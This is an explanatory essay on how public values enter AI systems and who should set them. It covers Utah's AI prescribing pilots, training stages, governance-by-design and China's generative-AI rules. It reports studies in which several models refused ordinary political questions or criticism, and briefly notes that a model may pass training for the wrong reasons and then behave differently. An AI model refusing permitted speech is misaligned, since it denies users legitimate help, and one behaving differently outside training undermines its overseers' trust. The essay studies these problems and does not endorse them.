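# Embedding public values in AI: what universities and public institutions can do

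## What are public values, and how do they enter an AI system?

Public values are the rights, duties and principles of government that nearly everyone in a political community endorses, even where people disagree about how to apply them. The term comes from the study of public administration. Scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence because the people who design AI systems decide matters that communities have usually left to legislatures, courts and professional bodies, and because most of those designers work for private companies. Embedding public values in AI means building these shared commitments into a system's training and instructions, and into the contracts, standards and laws that govern its use.

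In January 2026, for example, a company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for residents of the US state of Utah through an AI chatbot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive state laws for AI companies. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and doctors review the output for the first 250 patients.

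In September the state went further and let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. Under the plan described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the results each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

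Each of those numbers is a judgement about what matters. Requiring a doctor's signature on every prescription catches some errors, but it also takes time and money, so some patients go without. Dropping the requirement would let more patients get treatment but leave some errors uncaught. Keeping the old rule is also a choice, one that puts caution above access. Evidence can narrow the disagreement, and Utah has collected some. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, though the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. But even complete figures would not settle how many minor errors are acceptable for each extra patient treated.

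People in Utah also disagree about who should make that judgement. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the refill program. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania criticises Utah's approach in his essay *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah: A Flawed Regulatory Playbook* (2026). He does not oppose AI prescribing as such, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

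### Bozeman's definition and survey

In an influential 2007 definition, Barry Bozeman, a professor of technology policy and public management, described public values as those that give a society a "normative consensus" about three things: the rights, benefits and prerogatives that citizens should and should not have; what citizens owe to society, to the state and to one another; and the principles on which governments and policies should rest. All three parts bear on the Utah case. Access to health care is a benefit that citizens may think everyone should have. A prescriber's duty of care is something one person owes another. The idea that officials should answer for what they authorise is a principle of government.

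John P. Nelson, Bozeman's co-author on a book about innovation and public values, calls these values "the common sense of a political community" in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Nelson finds them in constitutions, major laws and court decisions, and also in speeches, songs and monuments. The values change slowly because they come out of long political struggle and compromise.

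Since the definition rests on what people in fact endorse, a survey can test it, and Bozeman put a list of candidate values to more than 2,000 US citizens. Nelson reports which of them came near to unanimity:

- Over 90% supported free speech, religious freedom, gender equality, physical liberty, physical safety and security, and equal access to civil rights.
- Over 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and protection for the interests of minorities.

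The definition doesn't specify how close to unanimous agreement on a value must be, so the 80% and 90% thresholds are conventions. Nelson predicts that many more goals would pass 90% in smaller jurisdictions, such as single states, which seems plausible.

Nelson and Bozeman judge new technologies against nine public values: public health, environmental health, public safety, national security, civil liberties, equal rights, the rule of law, democratic governance and widely shared economic prosperity. They offer the list as a guide to issues to check. The two scholars drew on American history and political culture to compile it, rather than simply copying the survey. Environmental health, for instance, is not among the values that Nelson reports as passing 80%.

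### Neighbouring ideas

Several other terms sit close to this one, and the differences have practical consequences for AI.

Public opinion is the concept most easily confused with public values. A poll usually asks what people think of a proposal, and the answers can shift quickly as people learn more. Nelson cites Pew Research figures in which few Americans want AI to advise people about faith in God or matchmaking, or to help govern the country. A good product or a scandal could change those numbers. The commitment to religious freedom, which is a public value, is much older and firmer. Whether a poll measures opinions or values depends on the questions, and pollsters can ask about values directly, as Bozeman did.

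An individual preference is what one person wants for themselves. A patient may want an antibiotic tonight without talking to anybody but, as a citizen, may also want doctors to ration antibiotics so that the drugs keep working. Moore, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Creating Public Value*, use "private value" for the satisfaction of individual wants, and note that in a market the paying customer judges it. AI companies collect huge numbers of preferences through ratings and clicks, but adding them up does not produce a list of public values.

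Human rights overlap heavily with the survey's results, but they belong to everyone, including non-citizens, and still hold when a majority stops believing in them. Public values belong to a particular community and depend on its agreement. If nearly everyone in a community supported a policy that violated migrants' rights, an institution that considered only public values would build that violation into its systems. Some public values, such as national security, are not individual rights.

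Experts and companies have also published many lists of AI ethics principles. Some scholars see a consensus in them around fairness and nondiscrimination, safety and security, privacy, transparency and explainability, accountability, professional responsibility, human control of technology, and the promotion of human values. Nelson objects that the lists mostly reflect discussion among experts and computer scientists, and that they are too abstract to apply. The second objection seems equally true of Nelson and Bozeman's nine values. But public values have an advantage, because legislators and judges have spent decades deciding what "equal rights" requires in hiring or housing, and a designer can look those decisions up.

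Finally, "public value" in the singular is a different idea, from Mark Moore of Harvard. Moore (2021), like his book *Creating Public Value*, argues that public managers should create value from the assets the public entrusts to them, which include tax money, legal authority and people's willingness to contribute. Moore and colleagues define what an agency achieves by its outcomes rather than its outputs. If a health department renews 10,000 prescriptions, the renewals are an output, and the value lies in the patients whose blood pressure stays under control. Taxpayers and their representatives, who pay for the service, judge whether it was worth having. Moore's public value includes justice as well as welfare, so it overlaps with public values. But an AI refill service could reach thousands of new patients, and count as a success for the agency, while handling their records in a way that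 violates a public value such as privacy.

### Agreement on a word, disagreement about cases

"Everyone supports 'fairness' in the abstract," Nelson writes, and then points to the long American quarrel over affirmative action as a case where people disagree about what fairness requires. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses "public values" more narrowly, for the features of government bodies that uphold good governance, but one of its examples shows how the same disagreement can arise over software. In the example, a benefits program rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule treats every applicant alike but may exclude women who took maternity leave, so officials will disagree about whether it is fair.

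Two definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to identify patients who need a follow-up visit. In one group, 50 in every 100 patients need one, and in another, 20 in every 100 do. In both groups the system catches 80% of the people who need a visit and wrongly flags 20% of those who do not. For every 100 patients in the first group, it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right four times in five. In the second, it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right half the time. The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. No engineer can satisfy both definitions while the groups differ in need and the system still raises false alarms.

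Bozeman's own data show the same problem. *Public values* (Bozeman, 2019) asked respondents which values they endorsed and also gave them short stories in which they had to make a decision. Their decisions did not consistently match the values they had professed. Other American surveys have found similar patterns. More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech* found that over 90% of Americans, across party lines, see free speech as an essential part of being American, yet they differ on how to weigh it against safety and harm. A 2017 UMass Lowell poll found large majorities for democratic principles, but support split along party lines when the principles were put in a current context. European governments also seem to agree on few values. *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Entsminger, 2022) sorted the values in national AI strategies and could class only three as matters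 of consensus: freedom, responsibility, and "justice and fairness". It classed privacy, equality and democracy as contested.

A designer can therefore use a list of public values to identify which questions to ask about a system. The many people who make decisions as the system is developed answer those questions.

### From training data to the law

A language model goes through several stages before a patient or a benefits claimant encounters it. Companies control most of the early stages, where decisions shape the information the model contains and how it tends to answer. Later decisions limit how people may use the model, and public bodies currently have most of their power at the end of this process.

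**Training data.** A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of these steps, the model can continue almost any text, including text written by a doctor or by a quack. Values enter when developers choose which languages and sources to include and what to filter out. The company makes these choices, within copyright and privacy law. A public body could open library, archive and broadcaster collections on terms that it sets, pay for good text in smaller languages, or pass laws on what developers may use and must disclose.

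**Fine-tuning.** Next the developers show the model examples of requests with good answers and adjust the weights in the same way, so that it learns to respond to requests instead of just continuing the text. Somebody has to decide what a good answer is. If the example answers refer every patient with chest pain to an emergency department, the model will tend to do the same. Company staff and contractors write most of the examples, often with the help of other models. A medical board or a university hospital could write its own set and, where the weights are public, do the fine-tuning itself.

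**Preference training.** In this stage the model learns to give answers that score higher with people, or with another model acting as judge. In the classic version, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate scoring model to predict the raters' choices, commonly with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

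If answers A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either, and if A leads by one point, about 73% of raters would pick A. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Many now replace some or all of the raters with a model judge, a language model that scores answers against written principles.

The formula turns disagreement into a single number. If 60% of raters want a chatbot to urge a worried user to see a doctor and 40% find that patronising, urging gets the higher score, and training pushes the model towards it for everybody. The company picks the raters and writes their guidelines. The ratings it collects are individual preferences, from people whom no community chose as representatives. A public body could recruit raters who represent the population, publish the guidelines, or decide which questions should not be put to a vote of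 raters.

A **charter** is a written set of principles that a model is trained to follow. Companies call theirs a constitution or a model specification. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI writes and uses its charter. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. The highest are hard rules, mainly against catastrophic harm, direct physical harm and lawbreaking, which neither the businesses building on its models nor their users can override. Defaults, such as tone or level of detail, rank lower, and businesses and users can change them.

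In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically, which OpenAI would count as a violation. That puts intellectual freedom ahead of public health, one of Nelson and Bozeman's nine values. OpenAI made this choice, though many people would agree with it. Anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of staff have contributed text, and a group from several departments gives final approval. Outsiders can send feedback. A public body could propose wording to a company or write its own charter, as the builders of Switzerland's public language model did with the Swiss AI Charter.

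A charter changes a model's behaviour only as far as training teaches the model to follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the document. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

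**System prompt.** The organisation that runs a service can place its own instructions before every conversation, usually where the user does not see them. A hospital might tell the model never to discuss changing a dose. This is the easiest way for a public body to act, because it needs no training and takes effect at once. It is also fairly weak, because the model may fail to follow the instructions and the developer's own hard rules override them.

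Ordinary software around the model gives firmer control. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that its system can select only from treatment pathways approved in advance, so even a persuasive patient should not be able to make it select anything else. In the Doctronic pilot, outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed to hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

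**Terms of use.** Developers also write and publish rules for customers, which OpenAI calls usage policies, and can cut off customers who break them. These rules apply to the people using the model, whereas a charter describes the model itself. A small clinic will probably have to accept them, but a government that buys on a large scale can negotiate different ones.

Public values enter an AI system partly through deployment rules, such as which patients and drugs it covers, when a human steps in and who checks the records afterwards. Public institutions already do much of this work. Utah's AI office set the phases of the refill pilot with Doctronic and can require changes if it sees new risks. Hospitals also have a part, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Intermountain and University of Utah Health among those that have signed on. A participating university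 hospital could require a doctor's signature for longer than the state does, or publish its error rates.

**Law.** Legislatures, regulators and courts set the outer limits and can overrule everyone else. Utah's officials used this power to loosen the rules. But they could waive only state law, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology, and it is unclear whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal review. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill program, the Associated Press reported in July.

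In a second renewal agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce suspended some enforcement of licensing rules but left patients' legal remedies intact. Courts have not settled whether a company is liable for its AI's mistakes as a doctor would be, because they have mostly "not been asked to yet", the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services. Some states have passed laws reserving such licences for humans, according to the law firm Quarles in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

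## Should universities and public bodies lead in setting AI's values?

Utah's officials could at least point to a state law that let them waive prescribing rules. A company that writes a charter for a chatbot can point only to its ownership of the product, although the charter may shape answers for people in dozens of countries. Many legal scholars and university leaders think public institutions should take the lead instead. Their reasoning comes down to five claims:

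1. People who design AI systems make choices about values, whether or not they intend to.
2. Choices that bind everyone need **legitimacy**, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they disagree with, usually because of who made it and how.
3. Companies lack that legitimacy.
4. Public bodies have it or can acquire it.
5. Universities add breadth of knowledge, openness and freedom from shareholders.

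### Technical settings as value choices

The US Census Bureau protects people's answers with differential privacy, a method that adds small random errors to the figures it publishes. Larger errors hide individuals better but make the count for a small town less reliable. Statisticians can calculate this trade-off, but not how much accuracy a town should give up for its residents' privacy. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) reports that the bureau published sample data made with different settings so that outsiders could see how each one affected the numbers.

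UC Berkeley professors Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger call this kind of policymaking **governance-by-design**, meaning the deliberate use of a technology's design to carry out a policy or protect a value. Their earlier article, *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), covers older disputes, such as those over digital locks on copyrighted works and police access to encrypted data. A lock that blocks all copying also blocks copying that the law allows, without a judge reviewing the case. They warn that people eventually stop noticing that anyone made a decision.

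Even if all this is right, the claim may be too broad to be useful. Developers make a huge number of small design decisions, most of them trivial, and no legislature could review them all. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes limiting public rule-setting to systems that have a real effect on what people can say and see, on the opportunities open to them, or on how courts and agencies treat them. Publication and registration may be enough for the rest. This approach works well for a system with one job, such as screening benefit claims. It's harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may write a birthday poem in one conversation and explain someone's asylum rights in the next.

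### Why a system that works may still lack legitimacy

Abiri argues that making an AI system safe and accurate is not enough, because alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely, does not settle what gives anyone the right to choose those objectives. His main evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet provoked a long public quarrel over why a few firms should make the rules for speech. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because people also blamed the platforms for harassment and falsehoods, which makes it hard to separate anger at the results from anger at who was in charge. Research on procedural justice supports him more directly. It finds that people are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them when the authority listens, explains itself and treats them neutrally.

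Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, for a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, whether or not there are good reasons for that belief. He calls published, stable rules that officials apply consistently "thin" legality. "Thick" legality adds public authorship, reasons that ordinary people can follow and a chance to contest the outcome. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which thin legality made government policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The case for public leadership needs thick legality, because if belief alone counted, a government or a company could earn legitimacy with thin legality.

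Defenders of the market object that a chatbot doesn't bind anyone. People who dislike one company's values can use another's product, and competition offers more variety than any public charter would. For many purposes this is right. A religious school and a libertarian magazine can choose different assistants without needing a public body to choose one set of values for both.

People affected by a decision often don't choose the software behind it. A benefits office, for example, chooses the software that screens claims, and claimants cannot switch. Users also find it hard to compare values they can't see, and rival models may draw on the same material. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* of Chinese state media in AI training data. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. Five models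 from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. This shows that their training data included such material, but not that it slants their everyday answers.

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would write flyers and poems containing political criticism, and compared refusals by jurisdiction. It concludes that products built on many major models could be inadvertently spreading particular governments' restrictions on speech. A customer choosing between two such products might face the same restriction in both.

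### What companies know and what they lack

Companies know far more than governments about how models work, and they can change a model in days, while a law may take years. Mulligan and Bamberger concede that most technical expertise is in the private sector. Sceptics can also cite John P. Nelson, who writes in Issues in Science and Technology that societies brought in regulation, standards and other controls for mass agriculture, pharmaceuticals, cars and plastics only after severe harm.

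However, a company can know how to train a model without knowing how many prescribing errors a state should tolerate. A housing regulator may know little about neural networks but a good deal about how landlords discriminate. Public bodies can also set a goal and let companies quickly change how they meet it, which reduces the harm from delay but doesn't eliminate it.

In *Universities must steer AI in the public interest*, published in University Affairs, the provost of Toronto Metropolitan University argues that markets reward speed, scale and dominance, which makes it hard for a company to sustain ethical deliberation internally. She presents this as a description of how markets work rather than an accusation.

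Some companies have tried to fill the gap by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, gave its Oversight Board a founding charter, and the board publishes reasoned opinions much as a court does. Such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, as Abiri accepts, but they don't justify Meta's holding the power in the first place. A company could go further and ask a representative group of citizens to write its rules, and those rules might reflect more public input than a regulation that lobbyists drafted. But the company could still drop the exercise when it became inconvenient, unless a law or contract prevented it.

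Corporate support for public rules can also fade. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Mulligan and Bamberger record that by May 2025 he was asking senators for a single federal framework with a "light touch".

### The governance-by-design framework

Public bodies have some advantages in setting AI's values. Legislatures answer to voters, agencies must usually explain their decisions, and courts can overturn them. Abiri would have such institutions set the rules for AI because people already recognise their authority to make and revise rules.

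Public status doesn't guarantee good conduct. The University of Cambridge's *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI* (2025) cites Britain's Horizon scandal, in which the state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators based on faulty accounting software. A public agency's authority is acceptable because it gives reasons for its decisions and those decisions can be reviewed. It loses both safeguards when it hands decisions to software it can't explain.

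Mulligan and Bamberger designed their framework for this problem. In 2018 they identified four recurring faults in how governments regulate through technology. Officials choose fixes that are too broad, favour one value over others, lack technical skill, and let private parties settle public questions out of sight. To correct these faults, they propose three principles for regulators and one for designers.

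Regulators should start from the human and public rights a system may affect, and expect several to be involved. The paper questions rules based on risk alone, because a risk score doesn't show which value is at risk or who decided that it mattered. It cautions equally against focusing on a single right. A fraud detector, for example, affects privacy, equal treatment and the proper use of public money, and the balance among them may differ between tax and disability benefits.

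**Regulators should have the right tools**, including broad legal authority, technical expertise and knowledge of the field in question. Mulligan and Bamberger oppose a single AI agency, partly because of the risk of **capture**, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve those it oversees or those who fund it. Such an agency would focus entirely on a few very rich companies with similar interests, whereas existing health, housing and transport regulators deal with many industries and already know their fields. Four US senators took the opposite view in a 2024 letter, warning that companies would exploit the gaps between scattered regulators.

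Both dangers seem real. The framework is better suited to an AI system that screens mortgages than to the charter of a general-purpose model, which doesn't fall within any single agency's field.

Policymaking should stay public, and consultation doesn't ensure that if people can't tell that a technical setting decides a political question. Mulligan and Bamberger call for "political visibility" and give the Census Bureau's sample data as one example. A health department could do something similar by publishing how many patients an AI system would treat, and how many errors it would make, at each level of caution.

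Designers should avoid fixing values in technology where they can leave room for change. They should protect a right at the point where doing so is least intrusive, and provide "technological hooks that permit different value choices in different contexts". For a language model, this would mean training it to hold a few firm commitments and leaving most other choices to instructions or settings that a hospital, school or court could adjust.

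This fourth principle limits how far public values should be embedded in AI, because the more thoroughly a public body trains its values into a model, the harder it becomes for a later legislature to revise them. Flexibility also carries a risk, since a careless hospital can change any setting that a careful one can. Rules against helping someone build a weapon should probably be firm commitments.

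Mulligan and Bamberger illustrate the framework with initiatives from Joe Biden's presidency. Mulligan worked on AI policy in the White House for part of that time, so she is partly judging her own colleagues' work. The examples cover what officials ordered more than what changed as a result. The main example is an executive order of October 2023, which encouraged agencies to use their existing powers over AI and began a hiring drive for technical staff. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

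### What universities add

*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, makes the case for universities. Universities don't exist mainly to reward shareholders or launch products, so they can put openness and reproducible research first. Companies, meanwhile, have become more secretive, and the article reports that Google DeepMind now holds back some papers for six months. University Affairs adds that a university employs philosophers, historians, lawyers and psychologists as well as engineers, and together they may notice consequences that a product team would miss.

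Openness, though, doesn't settle which values a model should have. Anyone can inspect a fully open model, but its builders still chose how it behaves. Universities don't have shareholders, but industry still pays for a good deal of academic AI work. The Stanford directors acknowledge that universities lack the computing power, data and engineers to train students for work on large models. The Toronto provost acknowledges that university labs first developed many of the foundations of today's commercial systems, perhaps with too little ethical reflection.

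Academics are also unelected, and they differ from the wider population in education, income and often politics. Nelson, a scholar of innovation policy, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that experts cannot work out in advance what goals citizens will have. This objection succeeds against any proposal to let professors choose a society's values, but it has much less force against a university that runs a citizens' forum, explains the technical options or tests whether a model follows rules that others wrote.

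Alex Reid, a professor of digital rhetoric, raises a different objection in *Post Hoc Public AI* (Reid, 2026). The usual argument, he writes, is that AI will transform society, universities must adapt to social change, and they have a duty to the public good, so they must transform themselves to use AI for the public good. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, usually unspoken, that universities must respond to AI by taking part in its development, infrastructure and governance. Without that premise, Reid points out, someone could accept everything else and conclude that universities should resist AI. A university may already have bought the computers before anyone makes that case.

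Reid's example is the Buffalo Statement for Public AI, which came out of a conference on his campus in the summer of 2026. The statement concedes that universities can't outspend big technology companies and proposes that they "out purpose them" instead, adding that "different purposes need not be competing purposes". Reid takes this to mean that universities would steer AI by adopting a purpose that doesn't compete with the industry's. He also asks what "the principle of AI for good" rules out, since hardly anyone advocates using AI for evil.

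Reid is right about the gap. A defender could fill it by claiming that AI will spread whatever universities do, and that they can improve it more by taking part than by staying out. That empirical claim may be true of some activities and false of others, and it doesn't require universities to adopt AI. A university can test hospital software, advise a legislature or publish evidence against a product while keeping AI out of its own classrooms. The public duty therefore supports involvement in governance more strongly than it supports buying or building AI systems.

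### China's "core socialist values"

China is the hardest case for anyone who wants governments to lead. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age and health, and to respect privacy. Much of Article 4 would look familiar in a European or American policy. The Decoder noted that the final rules were milder than the April draft, which had proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan and security reviews for every model.

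Officials have since attached numerical thresholds to these phrases. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 types of risk, eight of them under socialist core values. A provider samples each data source and must reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.

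To meet these targets, the standard also suggests that a provider keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each socialist-values risk, and update it weekly. The provider should test the model on at least 2,000 questions. It should also keep separate banks of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

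Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations with each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

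The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation caused the refusals, but they don't claim to have proved it. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, came out before the rules took effect, which fits their suspicion, but its academic origins might also explain the difference. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

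China's system meets several of the conditions that advocates of public leadership set. A public authority wrote and published the values, and eight universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, helped draft the standard. So public authorship and academic participation can't be sufficient, and an advocate who asks only for these has no grounds for objecting to the result.

Elected governments have political agendas too, so the worry isn't limited to undemocratic states such as China. The US government's purchasing rules on "unbiased AI" have raised a similar one. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares six jurisdictions and treats the American dispute over "truthfulness" in AI outputs as a sign of how fragile agreement on public values can be.

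However, leaving values to companies offers little protection from a government determined to impose its views, because it can do so through private firms even without a formal role in writing charters. Chinese companies did the filtering themselves because the state made them responsible and could fine them or shut them down. The useful safeguards are limits on what any government may impose, and independent people who can find out when a government exceeds those limits.

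### Defining, encoding and checking

Setting AI's values involves defining them, encoding them in a system, and checking the result. Much of the argument about who should lead treats these three jobs as one.

Legislatures, courts and regulators are well suited to define AI's values, with help from the public and from professions such as medicine. They have the authority to settle disagreements, and people can remove or overrule them. Universities can supply evidence about what people think and what effects each option would have. Public bodies should also listen to companies because they know what is feasible, while recognizing that companies have a stake in the outcome.

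Whoever trains or configures a model, usually a company, is well placed to encode values in it. Encoding always involves interpretation. An engineer told to make a system fair, for example, must still choose whether its error rates or the reliability of its flags should be equal across groups. Developers should publish such interpretations and send the contentious ones back to the body that defined the value. Abiri suggests translating publicly written rules into a model's prompts and guardrails, then auditing the model against the public text, so that anyone can trace its behaviour to the source.

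People who neither set a model's values nor built the model should check it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness, but Fortune noted that the score came from the company's own evaluation. China's internet regulator registers services, audits them and punishes violations of rules that it helped to write. Academics have an advantage in checking. Pan, at Stanford, and Xu, at Princeton, published their questions and data so that others could repeat or dispute their test. Regulators are better placed to demand internal records, which companies can refuse to give a professor. A university that builds its own model needs outside checkers as much as a company does.

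Human review of an AI system is not always an effective safeguard. Reid borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's phrase "reverse centaur" for a person who must keep up with a machine and take the blame for its mistakes. A doctor with 20 seconds to approve each AI prescription is an example.

Under this division of work, public bodies lead in defining values, and universities have a larger role in checking than in the other two jobs.

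### Telling a public value from a government's programme

If public bodies define AI's values, people need a way to tell when a government has passed off its own programme as the public's. Bozeman's definition and the legal work on legitimacy suggest four tests.

Universities and public bodies should build a value into AI only if nearly everyone endorses it, including people who voted against the government, and only if people can safely say no. The Chinese Communist Party's official list of core socialist values has 12 items, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and most people anywhere would endorse those words. That agreement doesn't extend to every rule officials derive from the list, such as a ban on harming the nation's image, so people have to agree on how a value is interpreted as well as on the word.

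One test of whether a value belongs to more than one party is whether it survives when a different party takes office. Biden's executive order on AI didn't survive, but privacy, one of the values it named, still has the support of Americans of both parties. In China the same party has governed since 1949, so nobody knows which of its declared values would outlast it. The test favours old values and should count as evidence rather than proof. Racial segregation, for example, survived many changes of governor in the American South. It would have failed a test of how widely people agreed with it, provided that the test counted Black residents, most of whom couldn't vote.

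The procedure should be open, so that the public can see who proposed a value, what evidence they used, who objected and why the final wording was chosen. China does better here than one might expect. Officials published a draft of the 2023 rules and then softened it, and the later standard names its drafters. But publishing a rule satisfies only a thin notion of legality. In an open procedure, critics can also challenge the rule's purpose without fear of punishment, and officials must answer them.

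Anyone the system harms should be able to challenge the decision before an impartial body, get a timely answer and obtain a remedy. There should also be a way to change the rule itself. China's Interim Measures require providers to accept complaints and let users report services that break the rules. But they don't provide an independent hearing for a user who thinks a model wrongly refused a question, or any way to challenge Article 4.

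By these tests, the protection against discrimination in Article 4 has a good claim to be a public value in many countries, but the ban on harming the nation's image does not. A legal text can contain both, so an institution should apply the tests to each clause separately.

A policy that fails the test may still be lawful and even wise, and an elected government is entitled to pursue it. But the government should put the policy somewhere a successor can easily change it, such as a contract term or a system prompt for its own agencies. Officials should have to show that a policy passes the test before they ask a company to train it into a model that everyone uses.

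## How can an institution find out which values the public shares?

An institution needs to find out what people think before it can claim that nearly everyone endorses a value. It can read constitutions and settled law, survey the public, bring members of the public together to deliberate, or let people vote on one another's statements online. These methods may produce different results because they involve different people and different questions.

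| Method | Whose views it records | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutions and settled law | Past legislators, judges and voters | Shows how a community has applied a value to real cases | May not match what people think now |
| Surveys | Hundreds or thousands of people, ideally chosen at random | Shows how widely people hold a view | Most people answer quickly, with little information |
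| Deliberation | Dozens or hundreds of people, chosen to resemble the population | Shows what people think after learning and discussion | Organisers choose the information that participants hear |
| Online opinion mapping | Anyone who is invited or who joins | Finds statements that opposing groups both support | Participants often select themselves |

### Constitutions and settled law

Legal research needs no participants, but researchers have to choose which texts to study. They might begin with constitutional rights, then collect the laws that apply them and the court decisions that interpret those laws. For each text, they ask what it protects, how large a majority supported it and whether later governments kept it. They can then write a principle in as much detail as the law supports. For instance, "treat people equally" might become "do not help a landlord reject applicants because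 of their religion".

Nelson gives a recent example in Issues in Science and Technology. In the Take It Down Act of 2025, the US Congress banned publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it, which is close to consensus by the standards of American politics. A developer could reasonably derive a firm rule from that law.

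This method takes few resources, but a law reflects what people with power agreed on when they wrote it. The US Constitution originally required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Constitutions are also hard to amend, so a clause can outlast its public support. And there is little settled law on new questions, such as whether a chatbot should let a lonely user treat it as a friend.

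### Surveys and sampling error

A survey can test whether people still support what the law protects. In the simplest design, researchers pick names at random from the whole population, so that everyone has the same chance of selection. The results will still differ somewhat from the truth because of who happens to be picked. The usual formula for this sampling error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

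Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people surveyed. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true figure.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey and half of them support a proposal. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so true support probably lies between 47% and 53%. If 82% endorse a value, the margin is 2.4 points and the range is 79.6% to 84.4%. A researcher using an 80% threshold can't be confident that this value passes. Halving the margin would take 4,000 people. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. If the survey includes 100 members of a religious minority and they split evenly, the margin for that group is almost 10 points.

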